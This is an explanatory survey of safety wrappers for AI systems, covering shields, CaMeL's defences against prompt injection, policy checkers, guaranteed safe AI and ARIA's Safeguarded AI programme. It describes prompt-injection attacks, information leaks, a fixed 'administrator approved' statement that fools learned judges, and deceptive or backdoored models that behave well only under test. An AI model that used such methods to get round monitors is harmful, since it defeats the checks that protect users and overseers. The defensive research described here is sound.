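In Simplex, an engineer designs the backup and works out when to switch to it. A shield is a wrapper that an algorithm computes from a safety property and a model of the environment. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review the use of shields in reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. (Proposals for guaranteed safe AI include a similar component, the gatekeeper.)

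To compute a shield for the car, we can model the road as a row of cells with the wall at the end. The state is the car's speed, from 0 to 4, and the number of free cells ahead. At each step the agent speeds up by 1, keeps its speed or slows down by 1, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. The safety property is that the car never hits the wall, meaning it never moves more cells than are free ahead.

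The algorithm works backwards from the crash. It first finds the states in which every choice causes a crash immediately. At speed 4, even slowing down moves the car three cells, so the car will crash if it has 0, 1 or 2 free cells. The algorithm then adds every state in which all choices lead to a crash or to a state it has already found. For example, at speed 4 with 4 free cells, slowing down leaves the car at speed 3 with 1 free cell, and it will then crash because it must move at least two cells. A third round adds speed 4 with 5 free cells, and a fourth adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. From each remaining state, at least one choice leads to another remaining state, so the car can avoid the wall forever.

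If the road is wet, the car may slide one extra cell whenever it moves. The algorithm then assumes the worst outcome of each choice. The safe states are those with at least this many free cells:

| Speed | Free cells needed on a dry road | Free cells needed on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |

The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a safe state. Suppose the car is at speed 3 with 6 free cells on a dry road. Speeding up would leave it at speed 4 with 2 free cells, but it would need 6, so the shield blocks this. Staying at speed 3 would leave it with 3 free cells, which is just enough, and slowing down is also safe. On a wet road, the shield would permit only slowing down.

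The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. Either way, the proof does not depend on how the agent chooses. The safety property does not require the agent to do anything useful. A car that never moves satisfies it, just as the empty list satisfied the first specification of sorting.

The computing time grows in proportion to the model's size. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states and designers can often shrink a model by leaving out features that do not affect safety, such as the car's destination.

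### Experiments with shields

Könighofer and colleagues tested shields on a simulated drone that had to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone. They designed the shield on the assumption that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed, even during training, and learned the task much faster than an unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but crashed many times before it learned to avoid collisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) also found that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all its experiments.

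A shield that assumes the worst can rule out too much, because no route near buildings is safe if a gust could always blow the drone into one. In a second experiment, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step, and the shield permitted an action if the agent could still keep the risk of a crash in the next 20 steps at or below a threshold. With a threshold of zero, the agent learned to fly the long way round a building. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded agent. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

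These thresholds do not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that takes four steps, choosing at each one between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The overall risk is meant to stay within 10%. At each step the shield permits the risky action, because the agent could still choose the harmless one at every later step. An agent that takes the risky action every time therefore obeys the shield, but its total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

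Both drone experiments took place in small grid worlds. Real cars and drones move continuously, and for them engineers often use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. For the car, h can be the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the maximum deceleration. The wrapper permits any action that keeps h from falling faster than αh per second, where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. At the edge, h is zero and cannot fall at all, so the car must brake fully.

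With v = 20, b = 8 and α = 1, a car 45 metres from the wall has h = 20. It may keep its speed, which makes h fall by 20 per second, but it may not accelerate. At 35 metres, h is 10, and the car must brake with at least half strength. This method avoids listing the states, but somebody has to find a suitable h and prove that a permitted action always exists.

### What a monitor can enforce

Shields and barrier functions come from robotics and control. In computer security, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a running program and stop it before it violates a policy, and proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

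The monitor must decide whether to stop a run using only the steps so far, without knowing what the program will do next or what it would have done with other inputs. If it stops a run, it does so after finitely many steps, so the policy must count those steps as a violation whatever might have followed, which makes the policy a safety property.

Schneider's example is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. No monitor of this kind can enforce "every program eventually gets to use the printer", because a program's turn could still come no matter how long it has waited. "Every program gets the printer within a minute" is a safety property, but a monitor may be unable to enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing.

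A monitor that observes a single run also cannot enforce secrecy exactly. If a program prints "yes", whether this reveals a secret depends on what it would have printed if the secret had been different, so checking for a leak requires comparing several possible runs. The proof that seL4 can stop one program from reading another's data can make this comparison because it is based on the kernel's code, not on a single run. A monitor can only enforce a stricter policy that rules out leaks, such as forbidding all messages after a file has been read, which also blocks harmless messages.

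*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theorem to AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as email or a payment system. One example is the policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor that can hold actions back could enforce this by delaying each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot enforce it, because the confirmation comes later and an agent cannot take back a payment.

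### Prompt injection and CaMeL

An AI agent that reads email may obey an instruction in an attacker's message, such as one to forward the user's correspondence to a stranger. Willison, who named this kind of attack prompt injection, explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the user's instructions and the untrusted text reach the model as one stream of tokens, and nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow only the user's instructions. Developers can train a second model to detect these attacks, but Willison considers even a 99% detection rate a failing grade, because an attacker will search for the 1% that the detector misses.

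In 2023 Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot call tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which builds on this design and fixes a flaw in it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, which fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder there. An instruction in the email to delete all files has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files and the quarantined model cannot add one.

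An attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, which was the flaw in the two-model design. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The address came from an email, so the address and anything the program derives from it are untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send email only to trusted addresses". If the address isn't trusted, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

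*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls always follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but cannot add a branch. The guarantee holds no matter how easily an attacker can fool the quarantined model.

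*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that an agent with this design cannot handle a task whose steps are in untrusted data, such as "do whatever the attached checklist says", because the privileged model would have to read the checklist to write the plan.

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents on banking, travel, office and messaging tasks, with and without planted attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of the benchmark's tasks, and attributes many of the failures to policies that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attacks. In 22 of the other tasks, the plan did not do what the user wanted, which a better model might fix. Most of the remaining 26 failed because CaMeL blocked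 the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policy checks halves CaMeL's success rate on the banking tasks.

### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection if an attacker persuades the user to paste in a harmful one. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, also note that CaMeL does not check the text it shows the user. A summary of a malicious document may repeat the document's instructions, and the user may follow them. Secrets can also leak through side channels. If a program contacts a website once for every unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

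Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL's tagging. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "no", and changes it to "yes" only if a customer's balance is below £1,000. CaMeL tags the variable as secret when the program makes the change. Otherwise the variable stays public, but its value still reveals that the balance is at least £1,000. Schneider's theorem explains why this is hard to avoid, since the leak depends on what the program would have done in a different run, and CaMeL tracks only the actual run.

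Garby and colleagues' own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents with stricter tracking rules. They proved in Lean that, for every program in the language, changing the secret inputs does not change the probabilities of the public outputs, although whether a program finishes may still reveal something about those inputs. The theorems describe the program that calls the model, whereas CaMeL has no comparable theorem. On the banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL does without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem guarantees only that information flows as the labels and the programmer's explicit exceptions allow, so the two successful attacks do not contradict it.

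Combining protected agents can also weaken their protection. Two of Schneider's monitors on one program enforce both policies, but CaMeL agents don't combine as safely, because each assumes that its user is trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when one agent gives tasks to another, text that the first treats as untrusted can reach the second as part of its instructions. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none succeeded once the agents passed untrusted data to each other through a separate channel.

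### Written policies for tool calls

Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies. After two decades in application security, Willison still finds such rules hard to think through, so he is nervous about leaving them to ordinary users. Asking users to approve each doubtful action does not solve the problem, because people who see too many requests start approving all of them.

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, extends the range of policies that an engineer can write. For example, a policy for an agent that handles security incidents might require that every ticket it opens is eventually resolved or passed to a specialist. This is a liveness property, so no monitor could enforce it. CaMeLoT can check it because CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan in advance. Before the agent takes its first step, CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker,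 a program that examines every possible path through them. If some path leaves a ticket open, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.

The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for this agent, and CaMeLoT rejected them all. A simplified version of CaMeL rejected one, which they expected because they had chosen policies that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeLoT allows for a loop repeating any number of times, so it may also reject safe plans. Its guarantee covers only the plan, so a ticket could still stay open if the ticketing system fails.

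Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, try to automate policy writing. They use one language model to translate an organisation's documents into Cedar, a formal policy language, and another to criticise the result. A conventional program then checks each of the agent's actions against the policies. On a medical benchmark, these policies covered substantially more of the written rules than earlier hand-coded ones. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that the guarantees of all such systems depend on the policy being correct, and that developers typically leave the translation to a language model without validating it. If the model leaves out an exception for emergencies, the wrapper will enforce the rule even in an emergency.

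### Certificates for actions

A wrapper can also require the untrusted side to supply the proof. In 1997 George Necula introduced proof-carrying code for computers that run programs from strangers. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program must attach a proof that it satisfies the policy. The owner's computer only has to check the proof, regardless of who wrote the program or why.

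*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes something similar for individual actions. An agent that wants to pay an invoice would attach a short cryptographic proof that the payment complies with a formal policy. To make this possible, Gabbay turns the policy into a polynomial that equals zero if the action complies and is positive otherwise. An equation s = t becomes (s − t)². To require two conditions, he adds their polynomials, because two non-negative numbers sum to zero only if both are zero. To require at least one, he multiplies the polynomials.

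Suppose two items on an invoice must add up to the total, and only suppliers 17 and 23 may receive money. If the items cost a and b, the total is t and the supplier is r, the polynomial is

(a + b − t)² + (r − 17)²(r − 23)².

The polynomial equals 0 for items of 200 and 250, a total of 450 and supplier 23. Changing only the total to 460 makes it 100, and changing only the supplier to 20 makes it 81. The cryptographic proof convinces the bank that the agent has figures for which the polynomial is zero. The bank does not have to repeat the calculation, and the agent can keep some of the figures private. A false proof has a small chance of passing the check, just as randomised smoothing has a small chance of error.

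Gabbay's proposal is not yet a working system. Unlike proof-carrying code, it places no restrictions on how the agent works internally, so the agent could be a language model that nobody understands. The trusted base includes the compiler that turns the policy into a polynomial. Gabbay stresses that a certificate cannot show that the policy was good. A certificate also cannot show that the figures match reality. For example, a certificate for the invoice proves that the items add up, even if the supplier never delivered them.

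### Information the wrapper lacks

The car's shield uses the number of free cells ahead. If that number comes from a camera and the image-recognition software fails to detect the wall, the shield lets the car speed up. The safety guarantee then depends on a learned component that the proof does not cover. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can keep a system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

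Wrappers for software agents have the same problem. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that a program that inspects tool calls can miss indirect actions. For example, an agent may write a script that changes a shared code repository and run it later, and the tool call that runs it may not show the change. ActPlane therefore enforces policies in the operating system, which handles the action whatever caused it. In its tests, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives and slowed agents by 1.9%.

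The operating system can detect that a program is sending a file, but it may have no record of whether the user asked for this. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of checking an agent's actions depends as much on what the log records as on what the policy language can express. If the log does not record where a payment address came from, no policy can require it to come from the user.

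### The price of a strict wrapper

A wrapper's safety record means little without a measure of how much useful work the model can still do. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), an enforcement system lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks by 8.6 percentage points, even though a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

Strict checks can make an agent safer without lowering its success rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) improved both by adding short Python checks on the agent's tool calls and the state of a database. The success rate rose because some of the forbidden actions would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

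Checks like these work when somebody can state the rule exactly. Ray compares two rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. "Never send one person more than a fixed amount per day" requires only addition. "Never email personal information to someone who is not on the approved list" requires a program that recognises personal information. That program will probably be another learned component, which makes mistakes and can be a target for attackers trying to fool it. Ray added a fixed 16-token statement that an administrator had approved the action to the text read by learned components acting as judges. In 8 of the 11 models he tested, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

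Ray also used learned judges as gates for a small agent in 949 simulated attacks. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. A strict gate cut successful attacks to 4, but it blocked 78% of tool calls, and the agent completed only 18.0% of its tasks. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and left the completion rate almost unchanged at 24.3%, but 30 attacks succeeded.

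## What does guaranteed safe AI propose?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that give a checker a model of the AI system's surroundings, which it uses to compute a numerical limit on the risk. A checker that only limits a robot arm's speed cannot enforce the rule "scald nobody", because it would need a model of the kitchen and the people in it to predict what each movement leads to.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches. The group of 17 behind the paper includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who already had their own plans and realised at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park how similar those plans were.

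### Components and criteria

Each proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and outsiders can audit this evidence.

The definition adds a criterion for each component. The specification has to encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err toward overstating what could happen. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof that harm never happens, an upper bound on its probability, or an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing time.

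The system follows a policy π, which chooses actions based on what it has observed and done so far. Given a world model m, the specification assigns the policy a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is harmed. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range, for example above 0.9999. As in ordinary software verification, the theorem relates a model to a specification, but here the model includes the world around the program.

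Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" to cover the most important requirements on an AI's behaviour, which is broader than the formal term "safety property". A specification might therefore require an AI to be truthful. They exclude goals without an upper limit, such as "make as much money as possible", because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then stop optimising.

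The shield that kept a car from hitting a wall already had all three components: a row of cells, a rule against crashing, and an algorithm that worked backwards from the crash. Dalrymple and colleagues want to use such components for much more ambitious tasks. One of their examples is a "climate agent" that would devise geoengineering schemes and verify that they stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems.

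### Levels

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if somebody built it successfully.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
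| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
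| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic method that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Eventual coverage, starting with the likeliest failures |
| 8 | – | – | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

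A higher level does not mean that an existing system is safer. BEAVER's toxicity test relies on Detoxify, a trained classifier that makes mistakes, and would be at about level 4 for its specification. The car's rule against crashing is exact but would be at level 3.

One system can also mix levels, since engineers might have a rigorous model of their sensors and a much weaker one of the people nearby. For complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program and experts audit it. They consider only verifiers at level 8 or above strong enough for high assurance. A verifier at level 6 or 7 would cover everything if it ran for ever, but when it stops, nobody knows how much it has missed.

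### Why not just test?

The verifier's levels 1 to 5 are all kinds of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. Someone could also give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A deceptive system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then.

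Testing also relies on future conditions resembling those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's test results may no longer hold if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars. Even if conditions stay the same, they are too generous in writing that a car that completes a million miles safely probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million without failing. For 95% confidence, the car would need to drive about three million miles without failing.

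A proof based on last year's traffic would have the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They also want the system to monitor whether its observations fit the model, and to hand over control to a trusted backup if they don't.

The proposal includes a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One remedy is to deploy the system for a short time, then shut it down or put it into a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period.

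### A gatekeeper's decision

Suppose an AI system that runs an electricity grid wants to switch off a power line for repairs. The specification permits an action only if the chance that it causes a blackout is at most 0.0001. A gatekeeper, which lets an action through only if it can verify that the action is safe enough, has three world models:

| World model | Weight | Chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
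| The other lines are sound and demand is normal | 0.6 | 0.00001 |
| The other lines are sound and demand is high | 0.39 | 0.00002 |
| Another line has hidden damage | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.39 × 0.00002 + 0.01 × 0.004, or about 0.000054. This is roughly half the limit, so a gatekeeper that uses the average permits the repair. The worst-case chance is 0.004, 40 times the limit, so a gatekeeper that uses the worst case blocks it.

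Averaging over the models is right under Bayesian uncertainty, where we don't know which model is true but can give each one a probability. Under Knightian uncertainty, we have no good basis for those probabilities, so the cautious approach is to require that the action be safe under every model.

The decision here depends on how far the engineers trust the 1% weight given to the hidden-damage model. That model contributes about three quarters of the average, and if its weight were 2.2%, the average would exceed the limit. Engineers with good inspection records might tell 1% from 2.2%, but they could not do so for a kind of damage that nobody has seen before.

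Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a mixture of the two approaches, because a world model may return a set of probability distributions instead of one. For example, the engineers could specify a range of 0.5% to 3% for the weight of hidden damage. The gatekeeper would then use the least favourable weight, 3%, which gives an average of about 0.00013, and refuse.

The same method can deal with human behaviour, which is hard to predict. The model lists what a person might do without giving probabilities, and the verifier checks that the system is safe in every listed case. Könighofer and colleagues treated the second drone this way when they designed their shield. In their other experiment, the wind had a known probability, so the uncertainty about it was Bayesian.

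A gatekeeper that judges each action by its worst case across a set of models needs a rule for which models to consider. Otherwise, somebody could block almost any action by adding a model in which it is disastrous.

### Bengio's bound

Bengio proposes training a neural network to generate possible explanations of the data, each with a frequency that matches its probability given that data. In later work, he and other colleagues derived a bound on the probability of harm. The gatekeeper keeps every hypothesis that is plausible enough and uses the highest probability of harm under any of them. If the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, the real probability of harm cannot exceed this bound.

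Misleading evidence could make the true hypothesis look implausible, but the chance of this is limited. If the gatekeeper updates its weights correctly, the chance that the true hypothesis's weight ever falls to a given threshold is at most the threshold divided by its starting weight. Suppose the gatekeeper keeps every model with a weight above 0.1%. If the hidden damage is real and its model starts at 1%, the chance that the gatekeeper ever drops that model is at most 10%.

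At first the gatekeeper refuses the repair, because the model with hidden damage is still plausible. An inspector then examines the lines and finds nothing. If inspectors miss such damage 5% of the time, the weight of the damage model falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the gatekeeper drops it. The highest remaining chance of a blackout is 0.00002, so the gatekeeper permits the repair. (The chance of dropping the true model in this way is 5%, within the limit of 10%.)

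This method checks actions but doesn't verify the AI that proposes them or the neural network that estimates the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such estimates to approach the correct values with larger networks and longer training, but the gatekeeper has to use its current estimates. The bound also holds only if the hypotheses the gatekeeper considers include the true one or one that predicts at least as much harm.

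### Dalrymple's gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, planned to verify a neural network as well. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a process in which powerful AI models help experts write a world model and a specification, which people then audit. Other AI models search for proofs, and a simple checker accepts or rejects them. Training also turns a powerful general model into a specialised controller that is easier to verify. The specification might limit the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

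One kind of certificate for such a limit is a formula that gives each state a score for how dangerous it is. Suppose a grid's controller manages a battery, and the lights go out if the battery is ever empty. In the world model, each step under this controller adds one unit of charge with probability 0.9 and removes one with probability 0.1. An AI proposes the score 9⁻ʳ, where r is the number of units of charge in the battery.

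The checker has to confirm that the score is never negative, that it is at least 1 when the battery is empty, and that on average it never rises from one step to the next. The third condition holds because 0.9 × 9⁻⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ + 0.1 × 9⁻⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ = 9⁻ʳ. Together, these conditions mean that the chance of the battery ever running out cannot exceed the starting score, since otherwise the average score would have to rise. With five units the starting score is 1/59,049, or about 0.000017, which is below the limit of 0.0001. With four it is about 0.00015, so this certificate would not prove that the limit is met.

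The example assumes that the battery never fills up. A long enough run of bad luck would eventually empty a battery of limited size, so a useful guarantee would have to cover a limited period, as the guarantees in Dalrymple's plan do. If verification fails, a backup controller takes over, as in the Simplex architecture.

In this plan, the proof covers the specialised controller but not the powerful models that helped build it and find the proof. The checker rejects invalid proofs, but people have to find any mistakes the models make in the world model or the specification.

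Dalrymple's plan also accepts verifiers at level 7, which his paper with colleagues ranks just below the levels needed for strong guarantees. He added this level after feedback on the first version, to include methods that give only estimates, provided they also search for the worst cases. In the plan, "guaranteed" could therefore mean something weaker than a proved bound.

### Provably compliant hardware

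Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 proposal starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the machines' physical properties. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the plan, engineers would first build simple sensors, memory devices and processors, and use physics to prove that each one meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these components into larger systems, using the proofs about the components to prove properties of each system.

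Some of the specifications would be short. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens, and an AI chip with a proof that it stops working outside a given area or after a given date. These guarantees would limit what people and AI systems can do with the machines, but they would not prove anything about the behaviour of an AI running on an approved chip.

For software, Tegmark and Omohundro would replace neural networks with ordinary programs. An AI could write such a program directly, or interpretability tools could extract the algorithm that a network has learned. Engineers would then verify and run the program instead of the network. But Gross and colleagues had to construct proofs by hand even for tiny networks that find the largest of four numbers, so extracting an algorithm from a large language model is a distant prospect.

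Some specifications also need more than a world model derived from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

### ARIA's £59 million plan

In February 2024 Dalrymple published the first version of his plan as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million in funding. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA aimed to demonstrate the approach in one domain by the programme's end, possibly balancing electricity grids or managing supply chains.

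Each of the programme's three parts was meant to answer an objection. The first would create tools for writing world models and specifications, to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning part would train a controller that had verified safety bounds and outperformed unverified controllers, at least in simulation. The applications part would get an organisation to use such a system in practice.

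Dalrymple also had a political aim. He thought companies and governments might agree to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. They would have to believe that the approach would make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams were working on applications by April 2025. For machine learning, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on funded projects describes a competition in which up to five teams would spend three and a half months preparing proposals. One non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million.

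### The change of course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon provide many of the abilities the winner was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no winner.

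Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries in 2026 support his prediction, but only for writing proofs. The cancelled work also included training controllers that are easy to verify, and better general-purpose models do not automatically provide such controllers.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to provide access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA dropped the funding because it now considers that hypothesis false. A gatekeeper restricts only the AI behind it, so it offers little protection if attackers can use equally powerful AI without one.

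Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient by using AI to build verified versions of systems that people depend on.

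The £18 million went to the tools, including a common language for different kinds of mathematical model, a database that can require a proof before it stores a theorem, and ways for people to audit what AI agents write. ARIA also funds research on finding out what specifications people want. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Starting with cybersecurity

In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals for £20 million of funding, ARIA explains why it is starting with cybersecurity. An attacker who can only send data to a computer can exploit only what its code and hardware do, so engineers can in principle describe everything the attacker might try. AI is also making attacks cheaper, and HACMS showed that verified software can withstand professional attackers. Dalrymple adds that results come sooner in information technology than in other fields.

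This choice makes the world model much simpler, because the model has to describe processors and networks rather than cities or economies. The choice also leaves out attacks that rely on deceiving people, on badly configured systems, on compromised suppliers or on physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters), Ammann argues that AI that finds bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also need time to install the fixes. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs in advance. She calls it "genuinely hard" to get the specification and assumptions right for a real system.

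ARIA therefore combines formal proof with adversarial testing. In each eight-week cycle, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent red team that has watched the work then spends a week trying to break the component. The final week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA's call states that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks.

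ARIA has since announced eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in total funding. Their targets range from software containing AI agents to code running on millions of Android devices.

As of late November 2026, ARIA reported no working gatekeeper on its programme page. The earlier application it describes in most detail is medicine supply. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems, but ARIA reports no deployed controller with a verified limit on the probability of harm.

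## Can a model of the world support such proofs?

ARIA turned to cybersecurity partly because processors are much easier to model than cities or economies. "The lights stay on" is a very clear specification, but a proof that a grid controller meets it may be worthless if the model leaves out a damaged power line. The problem of modelling the world accurately would therefore remain even if people could specify exactly what they want.

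In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that this gap rules out strong guarantees about AI in the physical world for the near future. Steve Omohundro answered him in a long online exchange, and Nora Ammann replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Both Omohundro and Ammann had helped write the proposal Dickson was criticising, by Dalrymple and colleagues.

### Dickson's argument

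Dickson starts from the premise that proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not have. His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that to prove a new virus harmless, somebody would have to simulate years of its behavior inside a human body. A body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

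Omohundro replied that the rules of everyday physics are complete. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts and away from extreme gravity, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. A reader objected that nobody can calculate the behaviour of a large object from these theories. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, which they choose by experiment. This objection seems right, because a proof about a bridge would use the engineer's equations, so the evidence for those equations matters more than the completeness of particle physics.

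Omohundro's better reply was that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. His example is a weight on a spring, whose total energy stays constant. Suppose the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 2 joules. Stretching the spring by x metres takes 50x² joules, so the weight can never move more than 0.2 metres from its resting point. Friction only removes energy, so the limit holds even if the model ignores friction, but it fails if somebody pushes the weight.

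The spring example also helps answer Dickson's next premise, that nobody has enough data about the starting state of the world. He points out that a project at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. But the proof about the spring needs only an upper limit on the energy, not the weight's position or speed. Ammann makes the same point more generally, noting that a model can represent a temperature as below 50 degrees without giving its value. This answers Dickson wherever somebody can find a simple quantity that limits the danger, but nobody in the exchange offered one for a brain.

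His remaining premise is that engineering offers no precedent for such proofs. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%. Self-driving cars also come without a proof that they won't crash.

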